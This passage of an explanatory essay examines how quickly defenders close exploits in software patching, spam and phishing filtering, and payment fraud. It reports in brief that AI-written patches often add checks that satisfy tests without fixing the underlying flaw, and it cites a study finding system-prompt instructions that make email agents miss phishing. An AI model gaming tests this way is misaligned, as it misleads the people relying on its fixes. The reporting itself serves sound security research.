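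Some software owners write fixes much faster than others. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average excludes the 455 of 530 serious flaws that were still unpatched, so the true figure must have been longer. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the same model. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

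Anthropic attributes the difference to who owns the code. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign someone to fix it that day, whereas a report of a flaw in open-source code has to pass through strangers and volunteers. The companies may have started with easy flaws, which would skew the comparison, but it suggests that much of the delay comes from how the work is organised.

After a project releases a fix, makers of products that contain its code have to add the fix to those products, and owners have to install the update. Before the surge of AI findings began, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were exploiting.

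### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on an estimated 70 per cent of websites. In 2026, security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, according to TNW's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They affected versions as old as 5.4, which came out in 2012.

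Word of the flaws leaked before the patch was ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon later traced an attempted attack on its decoy servers to October 17. Decoys run by the security firm OffSeq received their first suspicious request late on October 20, about 16 hours before the fix. The PHP team had announced that it would release the fix at 14:00 UTC on October 21, and it published patched versions that day. OffSeq's decoys recorded a second kind of attempt at 16:21.

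OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counts attempts from nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours. Its decoys only record requests, so no attempt could have succeeded. Meanwhile, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026) describes mass patching worldwide. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

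Counting from Amazon's date, the time to exploit was about minus four days, so even instant installation would have come too late to prevent the first attempts. The response was still unusually quick, because the team had announced the hour of release. Administrators could have staff waiting, and those who couldn't patch at once could take a site offline. Shutting a service down closes the exposure window without a patch. Owners can accept an outage for one widely publicised emergency, but hardly for each of the thousands of flaws that vendors now patch every month.

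Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. There may have been no mass attacks because the defence succeeded or because the exploit was hard to use on a large scale, and there was no comparable group of unprepared websites to show which. Some servers probably remain exposed. OffSeq lists fixes only for version 7.4 and later, so the owners of older installations have to upgrade, which can break their sites.

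### Automated repair

If AI could also write the patches, one of the queues would shrink. The largest public trial was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven finalist teams built systems to find and fix flaws in them without human help. A patch counted only if the input that had triggered the flaw no longer did so and the program still passed its tests. According to DARPA's results, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the code and supplied patches for 11. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

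Tests like these can miss a bad patch. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, evaluates patches that two 2026 models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote for six serious and complex flaws. Few patches closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without causing unwanted changes in the program's behaviour. Many were narrow fixes, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the underlying cause. The researchers picked difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or wrong information, so the results don't show how often the models fail on ordinary bugs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

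People still approve most automated patches. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, a repair system announced in October 2025, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, and researchers reviewed each one before submitting it. TNW (2026) reports that an Anthropic scanning service announced in August 2026 also requires a person to approve every patch. Such systems cut the time needed to write a fix from days to minutes, but the fixes must then wait for review alongside the vulnerability reports, often by the same maintainers.

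### Whether defenders or attackers gain

Anthropic argues that defenders will have the advantage in the long run, because developers can search their code for flaws before attackers have access to it. Glasswing also gave defenders a head start with the strongest model. Attackers could still have the advantage in the short run. Other companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, as Anthropic expects, and each published patch shows attackers where a flaw was while many machines still lack the fix. Reported but unpatched flaws could also leak, as the PHP flaws did.

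The attack data so far slightly favour the defenders. By November 9, VulnCheck had linked 442 of the year's CVE entries to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on only two, or about 0.5 per cent. Attackers had used 1 per cent of the flaws given CVE numbers in 2025 by the end of that year. At that rate, four or five of the 442 would have been attacked, so the difference could easily be chance. Attackers also often take months to start using a flaw.

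Who gains from faster searching probably depends on how many parties a fix has to pass through. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox, fix it and send the update to users by itself, so faster searching helps it directly. For a library like wolfSSL, the finder, the maintainer, the makers of devices that contain it and the owners of those devices are all different people, and faster searching mainly adds to their backlogs. Structural fixes would help most there, because one change can replace many patches. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which pays for work on structural fixes, patching known flaws and automating repair.

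## Spam and phishing

A mail provider can change its spam filter without waiting for anyone to install an update, so it avoids most of the deployment lag that slows software patches. Spammers send unwanted advertising in bulk, and phishers send messages that lead people to fake websites that collect their passwords or card numbers. Both can also act quickly, replacing a blocked message or site within minutes at almost no cost.

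### How filters and blocklists work

A spam filter gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. One simple kind, naive Bayes, learns from mail that people have sorted. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new message as if they were independent. Providers set the threshold high because losing a real message is usually worse than seeing an advert. Large providers also look at the sender's address, the links and what recipients did with similar mail.

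Browsers add a second defence, a blocklist of known phishing addresses that triggers a warning before the page opens. Google Safe Browsing, the best-known list, protects users of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim et al., 2025) explains that a blocklist's operator has to collect suspicious addresses and confirm that the pages are fake before adding them to the list. Many phishers delay the confirmation by "cloaking" their sites, so that any visitor that looks like a security company's crawler sees an error or a harmless page.

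Blocklisting one address stops only that address, because the phisher can move the same page to another. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) reports that spammers can buy domain names in bulk for less than a dollar each. Ready-made kits let people with no technical skill copy a bank's website. In one campaign against Instagram users, attackers changed the addresses behind their links nine times in 24 hours, so their workaround time averaged under three hours.

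### The contest as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between the filter and the sender. The filter applies a rule, and the sender makes whichever change gets a message past it with the least effort, provided that delivery is worth the effort. The filter then adapts to the altered messages.

Suppose a filter gives a word one point for each doubling of its frequency in spam relative to legitimate mail, and blocks any message that scores more than 2. "Free" is eight times as common in spam, so it scores 3, and "pills" is 16 times as common, so it scores 4. An advert for free pills therefore scores 7. The sender could replace "pills" with "tablets", which scores only 1, but the advert would lose some customers and still be blocked with a score of 4. The sender loses less by adding harmless words. "Meeting" is eight times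 as common in legitimate mail, so it scores −3, and "agenda" is four times as common, so it scores −2. Adding both to the original advert lowers its score to 2, and it gets through.

Once many adverts contain "meeting" and "agenda", the filter retrains. If the two words are equally common in spam and legitimate mail, they score zero, and the advert's score returns to 7. The sender then has to find new words, which takes about as much work as last time.

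Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 when the sender could add up to 20 words to each. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for such changes by working out which spam the sender might have disguised as each message and how likely that spam is. It missed 93 of the spam messages with added words. When the sender replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

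These results favour the filter, which was given the sender's exact costs and method, while the sender didn't know that the filter had changed. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The filter began to treat words that the sender had used as signs of spam, so the sender dropped them. At the next retraining, those words appeared mostly in legitimate mail again, so the sender could reuse them to disguise spam. A filter that learns only from recent mail can therefore reopen an exploit that it had already closed.

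### How long phishing attacks last

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) timed phishing attacks using traces that victims leave. Many phishing pages load logos or other files from the company they imitate, or send victims on to its real website, so the company can see the visits. The researchers worked with a large financial company, which Lee and colleagues identify as PayPal, and traced visits to 404,628 phishing addresses between October 2018 and September 2019.

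The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services detected it about nine hours after the first visit, by which time 63 per cent of the victims had visited. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect, although they helped sooner. Two hours after detection, attacks were less than half as effective as just before it.

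The largest 10 per cent of attacks accounted for 89 per cent of the visits by known customers, and one campaign ran for 259 days on a single hacked domain. When the researchers reported such sites, blocklists often added the first address only after attackers had moved to another on the same server. Grouping the addresses by domain raised the average length of a campaign to 13.6 days. The exposure window therefore looks much shorter when measured by address than by campaign.

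Lee and colleagues measured how long phishing sites stayed online. They took 286,237 addresses from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. Over five months, their crawler visited each address every 30 minutes until three visits in a row failed. Half the sites were down within 5.46 hours, but the mean was 54 hours because some lasted for weeks. By Little's law, about 4,200 of these sites were online at any time.

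Google Safe Browsing listed 18.4 per cent of the addresses, after an average of 4.5 days. The median was only 5.8 hours, so a minority of very late listings pulled up the average. Google was not a member of the working group and had no access to its feed. It still listed more of them than any of the seven other blocklists in the study, the best of which contained about 6 per cent.

The paper also reports that 84 per cent of sites were down before Google detected them. Elsewhere it gives the same figure for sites that went down before the average detection time of 4.5 days. The second reading is more plausible, because the median site that Google listed stayed up for 7.9 hours, about two hours longer than the median time to a listing.

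Lee and colleagues measure how long a phishing site lasts from when its address appears in the feed, which leaves out any time it was active before that. They call this earlier period "minimal" and cite Oest and colleagues, but Oest and colleagues measured about nine hours between the first victim and detection, and most of the victims came during that time. The median site in Lee and colleagues' study lasted less than nine hours after it was listed.

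The newer study covers 1,654 brands but can't show how many people each site deceived. A site that stays online for weeks after its emails go out may deceive hardly anyone. The older study counts victims, but for only one company, and its data covered only about 39 per cent of the known phishing hosts that imitated that company. The two studies therefore can't show whether defenders became faster between 2019 and 2025.

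The share of visitors who were protected may have been higher than 18.4 per cent, because browsers can also recognise a phishing page by its features without having its address on a list, and Google may concentrate on the sites with the most visitors.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that phishers prolong a site's life by changing its appearance. Sites with more than 100 visual changes had a median life of 17 days, compared with under two hours for sites with one change. However, a crawler that visits every half-hour needs at least 50 hours to see 100 changes, so only long-lived sites could have entered that group. Changing a site's appearance may help it survive, but this comparison would look similar even if the changes had no effect.

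### Why ordinary spam is tolerable

Most people can use email without much trouble even though blocklists lag, partly because providers retrain their filters automatically. When someone marks a message as spam, the provider gets a new labelled example and can then block similar messages to its other users. The first recipients are still exposed before a campaign is detected. In Oest and colleagues' data, the first victim's report to the company came an average of 9.6 hours after a phishing campaign's first email.

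Providers can also check where a message came from. A standard called SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. Another, DKIM, has the sending server add a digital signature. A third, DMARC, lets the owner ask other providers to reject mail that fails both checks. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three. A spammer can meet the requirements with a newly bought domain, but that domain has no good reputation, and complaints soon give it a bad one that rewording the message doesn't fix.

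Spammers also earn very little per message, so a filter can make spam unprofitable without catching all of it. *Spamalytics* (Kanich et al., 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. A headline listed by ICIR, a research centre, put the rate at one success in 12.5 million emails. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) gives 40 per cent as a typical commission for advertising drugs. On a hypothetical $100 sale, a spammer would therefore earn $40 for sending 12.5 million emails, or $3.20 per million. If a better filter stops half of the messages that used to get through, this falls to $1.60, which may not cover the cost of sending a million emails.

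Phishing can pay much better than advertising pills through spam. At least 7.4 per cent of the known customers who visited phishing pages in the study by Oest and colleagues later suffered a fraudulent transaction, and a stolen account can be worth far more than a commission on a pill sale. A filter that makes spam advertising unprofitable may still let through enough mail for phishing to remain profitable.

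### Cutting off the banks

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010 and bought drugs, fake luxury goods and software from the sites. For 76 purchases, they learned which bank received the card payment. Three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam.

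A seller who lost a domain could buy another at once, but opening a new merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards, took days or weeks. The researchers found no middleman who would provide one in under five days. They suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the few foreign banks that served spammers. This would have made this kind of spam unprofitable, regardless of how the messages got past the filters.

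Banks and card networks acted on part of the idea. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the parent company of one of the three banks, in Latvia, confirmed it had dropped the customer involved. In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines. Owners of drug and software brands began making test purchases and sending the details to the card networks, which traced the seller's bank. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that a bank faced rising fines if it neither contested such a complaint nor acted on it.

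McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years, placing test orders and obtaining records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using the bank account within 30 days of a complaint about it. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. Banks commonly held back 10 per cent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, so a seller who lost an account could also lose this money, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

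The table, calculated from their counts, shows what happened to the next purchases from a network after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Type of seller | Accounts | Payment through the same bank | Payment through another bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
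| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints drove drug sellers to other banks but did not make them more likely to stop. Complaints seem to have worked better against sellers of counterfeit software, though the figures cover only 16 accounts. One large manufacturer had pursued every software network since November 2011, complaining about each new account as it appeared. Banks had little reason to accept customers whose accounts would soon cause trouble, and several networks closed. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software.

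The surviving sellers looked for ways round the complaints. Two software networks removed the complaining company's products, so it had no grounds for further complaints. Drug sellers replaced brand names with generic ones, and many also disguised their payments as sales of groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug payments with the wrong category code rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to close to 70 per cent by mid-2012.

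Some sellers asked customers for identity documents to screen out investigators, but this also drove away real buyers. One spammer complained that only about 10 per cent of orders now went through. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

Closing one account was another point fix, although sellers took much longer to get round it than to replace a domain. The software campaign was closer to a structural fix because it covered every seller and continued for as long as they opened new accounts. Such persistence seems rare. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reports that Visa and Mastercard seldom use their power to shut out scammers or the banks that serve them. A Visa executive testified that shutting them out wasn't worthwhile because scammers could get round it.

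Closing sellers' merchant accounts also works only against spam that sells something by card. Virus Bulletin pointed out in 2011 that much spam sold no goods directly. Phishers don't need a merchant account to steal a password, so the closures don't stop them and may even encourage other spammers to switch to phishing.

### Messages written by AI

Language models make it easier to disguise a message. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, every change to a message has a drawback for the spammer, partly because awkward wording puts off customers. A language model can reword a whole message fluently, and differently for each recipient, at almost no cost. By 2023, a researcher had used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised phishing messages for more than 600 British members of parliament, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). This weakens filters that rely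 on wording, but it doesn't give a new domain a reputation or remove a seller's need for a bank.

AI-written phishing messages deceive people about as often as messages written by skilled humans. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) summarises an experiment in which nearly 10 per cent of recipients gave up their login details. People who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible as others, even after training. *Network Intrusion Detection* describes what seems to be the same experiment, in which communications professionals wrote the human messages.

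Filters can catch such messages in tests. The researchers in that experiment also built a detector that recognised 98.96 per cent of AI-written phishing emails. Another system, which had learned only from ordinary phishing and harmless mail, achieved an F1 score of 91 per cent on 333 targeted AI-written messages. (The F1 score combines the share of phishing that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

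These tests resemble the first round of the game, before the sender has responded to the filter. The ordinary filter of 2004 also caught about 80 per cent of spam in that round and none in the next. The test messages may also be too easy to detect. For *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), researchers generated about 300 emails with ChatGPT and Llama, but many were unconvincing, partly because of the models' safeguards. A criminal could use a model without them. The researchers tested their detector on 88 emails, and because they had generated these themselves, the results don't show how much real spam comes from AI.

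Language models can also filter email. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two of them, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 AI-made variants. Both detected phishing well without special training but had trouble telling spam from legitimate mail. People also disagree about what counts as spam, since one person may want to read a newsletter that another considers spam.

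An AI agent that handles email on its own can also fail because of its operator's instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) searched for plausible-looking instructions that would make such agents miss phishing. With the worst ones it found, the agents failed more than 97 per cent of the time, whereas people fall for about 9 to 20 per cent of simulated attacks. An operator can rewrite bad instructions in minutes, but first has to notice that the agent is letting phishing through.

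## Payment fraud

The card numbers and passwords that phishers collect are worth something only if a payment made with them goes through. Banks try to stop these payments, and they can change some of their defenses much faster than others. Their models score each payment for fraud risk in a fraction of a second, and a bank can retrain a model within days. Security standards, such as the chip on a bank card, can block a whole type of fraud but take years to agree on and install.

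### Scoring each payment

A scoring model compares a payment with the customer's earlier ones and with past frauds. It uses details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the time since the last payment to estimate the probability of fraud. Depending on the score, the bank lets the payment through, asks the customer for more proof or declines it. Declining more payments stops more fraud but also turns away more genuine customers, so banks accept some losses. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the British banks' trade body counted £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud that its members stopped in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. (In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment.)

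To retrain the model, the bank needs recent payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine, and these labels arrive late. Staff soon check some of the payments the model flagged, but a fraud it missed is usually found only when the customer notices it, perhaps weeks later. Nobody reports that a payment was genuine, so the bank has to assume it was if no one has reported fraud after long enough. The latest payments, which contain the newest exploits, therefore have the least reliable labels.

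In a hypothetical case, criminals find a type of payment that gets past a bank's fraud model, and 1,000 of the 2,000 payments of this type in the first week are fraudulent. Customers report 200 of the frauds within a week and 600 within four weeks. If the bank retrains the model after one week, only 10 per cent of these payments appear fraudulent, and a model that declines anything with a risk above 20 per cent will keep approving payments like them. After four weeks, 30 per cent of the same payments appear fraudulent, and a model retrained on them will start to decline payments like them. By then the exploit has worked for about a month, even though the model scores each payment almost instantly.

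Scams in which people send the money themselves can take much longer to confirm. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been deceived. These scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual.

Faster transfers leave banks less time to check for fraud. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to complete instant transfers within ten seconds, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. Britain, by contrast, has let its banks hold suspicious transfers for up to 72 hours longer than usual since October 2024.

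### The chip card

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every payment. A thief who reads the data, for example with a device hidden in a cash machine's card slot, can write it onto a blank card and use the copy in shops. A chip holds a secret key that never leaves the card, and uses that key to compute a new code for each payment. The bank can check the code, but a thief who records one payment can't produce the code for the next. The chip is therefore a structural fix for copied cards, as long as the shop reads the chip and not the stripe.

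The card companies Europay, Mastercard and Visa published the first version of EMV, their shared standard for chip cards, in the mid-1990s. Many countries began to adopt it in the early 2000s. British shops had largely switched to it by 2006, but the United States started only in 2015, about twenty years after the standard came out.

One reason for the delay was that shops had to buy the new terminals while banks got most of the benefit, since banks usually bore the loss when someone used a copied card in a shop. The card networks changed this with a "liability shift", which from a set date put the loss from a copied card on whichever side had not installed the chip technology. An American shop that kept its old terminal after October 2015 had to cover the loss from any copied chip card it accepted. The deadline for fuel pumps, which are expensive to replace, was postponed twice, to April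 2021.

Britain did not get the full benefit of chip cards until slower countries adopted them too. Cards kept their magnetic stripes so that they would still work in shops without chip readers, and criminals used copied cards there. UK Finance reports that losses from counterfeit British cards were still £36.9 million in 2016, ten years after Britain's changeover. Losses fell to £4.7 million by 2021, which UK Finance attributes to the spread of chips around the world.

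### Whether the fraud moved online

A chip does not protect a payment made online or by phone, because the shop never reads it. Fraud on these "card-not-present" payments rose sharply in many countries right after they adopted chips, according to *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), a briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. This looks like a clear case of displacement, with fraud moving from in-person payments to remote ones.

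The American figures fit this account less well. Hayashi measured debit card fraud in basis points, each equal to one cent per $100 spent. She separated "dual-message" networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, from "single-message" networks, such as STAR and PULSE, which traditionally check a PIN. The card-not-present fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015 on the dual-message networks, and from 2.1 to 8.5 on the single-message ones. The table compares these rises with the changes after chips arrived in 2015.

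| Change in card-not-present fraud rate, in basis points | 2013–15 | 2015–17 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-message networks | +2.6 | less than +2 | slightly over +2 |
| Single-message networks | +6.4 | less than +3 | a fall |

On both kinds of network, the rate rose faster in the two years before chips than in the two years after.

Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that the counterfeit fraud rate on dual-message networks did not fall after the move to chip cards, and that the rate for lost or stolen cards rose. One explanation is that criminals could still copy the magnetic stripe and use it in many places, and a thief with a stolen card often needed no PIN. In 2023, counterfeit fraud still amounted to 8.0 basis points of in-person debit spending on dual-message networks, compared with 2.2 on single-message networks. All in-person fraud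 amounted to 14.2 basis points on dual-message networks, about twenty times the rate for cards in the European Economic Area.

Hayashi's other explanation is that American shops and banks already had fairly good defences for online payments by 2015, because so many people shopped online. Countries that adopted chip cards in the early 2000s had much less online trade and less reason to protect it. Both explanations are compatible with displacement, but if they are right, displacement depends on how firmly the old route is closed and how well the new one is defended.

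The evidence from the early adopters is also weaker than it looks, because the American card-not-present fraud rate rose before 2015 without any chip migration to push criminals online. The same could have happened elsewhere. Growth in online shopping alone can't explain these rises, since a rate already allows for it. Where fraud did move online, it took a long time to bring down. Card-not-present rates in France and Australia began to fall only in the mid-2010s, with better fraud scoring and stronger authentication, and stayed above 20 basis points until about 2020.

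The American liability shift affected who paid for fraud more than how much fraud occurred. Hayashi found that in-person losses on dual-message networks fell for card-issuing banks but rose for shops and cardholders. American shops already bore most of the losses from online payments. Their online loss rate on dual-message networks rose from 10.0 basis points in 2011 to 13.4 in 2021, while the banks' rate stayed at about 4. A shop can pass the liability to the bank by using 3D Secure, which asks the customer for a passcode or other proof, but Hayashi notes that few American shops adopted it. The extra step probably costs many of them more in abandoned purchases than it saves in fraud.

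### Strong customer authentication in Europe

European law made "strong customer authentication" mandatory, so shops could not choose whether to use it. Payers must prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The EU set the requirement in a 2015 directive, and the European Banking Authority issued the technical standards in 2018. The requirement took effect in 2020, five years after the directive.

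A December 2025 report by the EBA and the European Central Bank found that authenticated payments in the EEA, especially card payments, were generally less prone to fraud from 2022 to 2024 (summarised in EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require strong authentication. This comparison probably overstates the effect of authentication, because foreign purchases may be riskier anyway and criminals can choose shops that ask for less proof. If every shop authenticated its customers, some of those criminals would find another method.

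Many already have. The total value of fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* attributes most of the rise to transfers from bank accounts, where fraud grew by 24 per cent to €2.5 billion. Fraudulent card payments grew by only 4 per cent, to €1.3 billion. (The EBA also gives a 29 per cent rise for cards, but that figure measures losses, not the value of fraudulent payments.)

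Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that criminals make the payment themselves in most card fraud but persuade the account holder to make it in most transfer fraud. Such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, a sharp rise in its share from the year before, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025). Authentication can't stop this, because the person proving their identity is the account holder. Customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from transfers. More recent national figures suggest that the growth continued. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that losses from payment fraud in Ireland rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million.

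Criminals also get round authentication for card payments. According to UK Finance, they trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to buy things online or to add the card to a digital wallet. UK Finance credits the passcodes with reducing the average loss on online and other remote purchases, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But by its own figures, the average had already fallen to about £218 in 2019, before British banks had to use strong authentication for online card payments, so about half of the fall must have other causes.

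### Making banks repay tricked customers

To reduce scam transfers, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring banks and other payment firms on October 7, 2024 to reimburse victims of "authorised push payment" fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money. Campaigners had formally complained to the regulator about these scams in 2016, so the patch took eight years. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the rule replaced a voluntary code and split liability between the sending and receiving firms. The receiving firm holds the account the victim pays into, so it is well placed to spot accounts used to move stolen money.

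The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but only for transfers within the UK. The maximum payout is £85,000 per claim. The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime* reports that the regulator first proposed a £415,000 limit but lowered it after the industry objected.

The regulator's latest results, in PSR (2026), show that in the first 18 months, to the end of March 2026, firms returned £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible scams, and closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days. They rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had been careless. The PSR treats this as a sign that the prospect of a refund has not made people reckless, but the rejection rate also depends on how strict each firm is. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) reports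 that one firm rejected more than a quarter of its cases for carelessness, while others rejected none for that reason.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, also estimated the effect on fraud by comparing eligible scams in April to December 2023 with those in October 2024 to June 2025, counting only scams that victims reported within six months. The value of these scams fell by 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers.

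The firms with the highest scam rates before the rule improved most, which Frontier takes as evidence that the rule caused the fall. But unusually high rates in one period often return towards the average in the next, so these firms' rates might have fallen anyway. Interviews are better evidence for Frontier's conclusion. One firm called the rule the main reason for its investment in fraud prevention, and firms generally strengthened their checks on outgoing and incoming payments.

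UK Finance's figures, however, show total losses from such scams rising by 19 per cent in 2025. Both results can be right, because Frontier counted a scam when the payment was made, whereas UK Finance counts it when a firm closes the case and includes international and business payments that the rule doesn't cover. In its reply to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objected that figures by payment date are incomplete because some victims take so long to realise they were scammed. Frontier applied the same six-month limit to both periods, which makes the comparison fairer, but a shift towards scams that victims take longer to notice would still look like a fall in fraud.

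The improvement may also have been temporary. Frontier found that the number of scams rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of lower-value scams such as sales of goods that never arrive. The PSR's and The Paypers' totals imply that firms reimbursed about £107 million between April and September 2025 and £143 million in the following six months. Some of the increase could come from slower scams that victims had only just discovered.

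The rule may also have pushed some fraud into transfers it does not cover. Frontier Economics found that losses from scam transfers to foreign accounts, which are outside the rule, had risen by £39 million a year since 2023. If the rule caused all of that rise, the rise cancelled about half of the £73 million reduction. The consumer group Which? also pointed to sharp growth in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule does not cover either. However, both types of scam might have grown without the rule.

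Whether the rule was worth its cost depends largely on displacement. Frontier estimates the rule's net benefit in the first year at £17 million to £29 million. If the calculation includes the rise in foreign transfers and an estimated fall in scams not yet reported, the estimate ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

The mix of scams has also changed. Banks can now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, which helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor or builder. The share of losses from such redirected payments fell from over half in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. The check does not help when the victim intends to pay the account holder, as in a fake investment. Losses from these scams rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. Criminals switching from one type of scam to the other can't explain the whole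 change since 2020, because total losses grew by about £156 million over the same period.

Online platforms and phone companies are not liable, although 58 per cent of cases in the first half of 2026 began online and 16 per cent over phone networks, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The banks want these companies to help pay for prevention. The banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but a platform that removes a fake advert can protect customers of every bank at once.

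### Reading a stable fraud rate

The EBA describes the fraud rate in the EEA as stable at around 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments, or about €1 in every €50,000. This figure is rounded too coarsely to show whether losses grew in line with payments or faster. If the value of payments had not grown at all, the increase in losses from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion would have raised a rate of exactly 0.002 per cent to 0.0024 per cent, which still rounds to 0.002.

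The fraud rate is also a poor measure of the risk to households. At that rate, €4.2 billion of fraud implies about €210 trillion of payments, much of it large transfers between businesses. Fraud against individuals could rise considerably without much effect on the total.

Fraud on British cards fell from 8.4 basis points of card spending in 2016 to 5.7 in 2025, but total losses barely changed because people spent more by card. The number of cases doubled (see the table, based on UK Finance figures). Each case is one card, so a person with two affected cards counts twice.

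| Type of card fraud | Losses in 2016 | Losses in 2025 | Cases in 2016 | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card | £36.9m | £4.7m | 109,000 | 18,000 |
| Remote purchase | £432.3m | £423.5m | 1.44m | 3.20m |
| Lost or stolen card | £96.3m | £109.8m | 231,000 | 449,000 |
| All types, including others | £618.1m | £594.9m | 1.82m | 3.78m |

The rate fell because criminals' takings from cards did not keep up with card spending. This is a success for the banks, but many more customers had to report a fraud and replace a card. An overall rate can also combine opposite trends. In the first half of 2026, British losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2 per cent, while losses from fraud in which customers made the payments themselves rose by 22 per cent.

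A stable rate also doesn't measure how quickly banks close exploits. By Little's law, losses could stay level if criminals found exploits twice as fast and banks closed each one in half the time.

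## Search rankings and search spam

A search engine ranks web pages by score, and its owner can change the scoring at any time. Pages with high scores get more visitors, so many people try to raise the scores of pages that don't deserve to rank well. Google, by far the largest search engine, can demote such a page within hours, but some exploits of its rankings have worked for years.

### How signs of quality become targets

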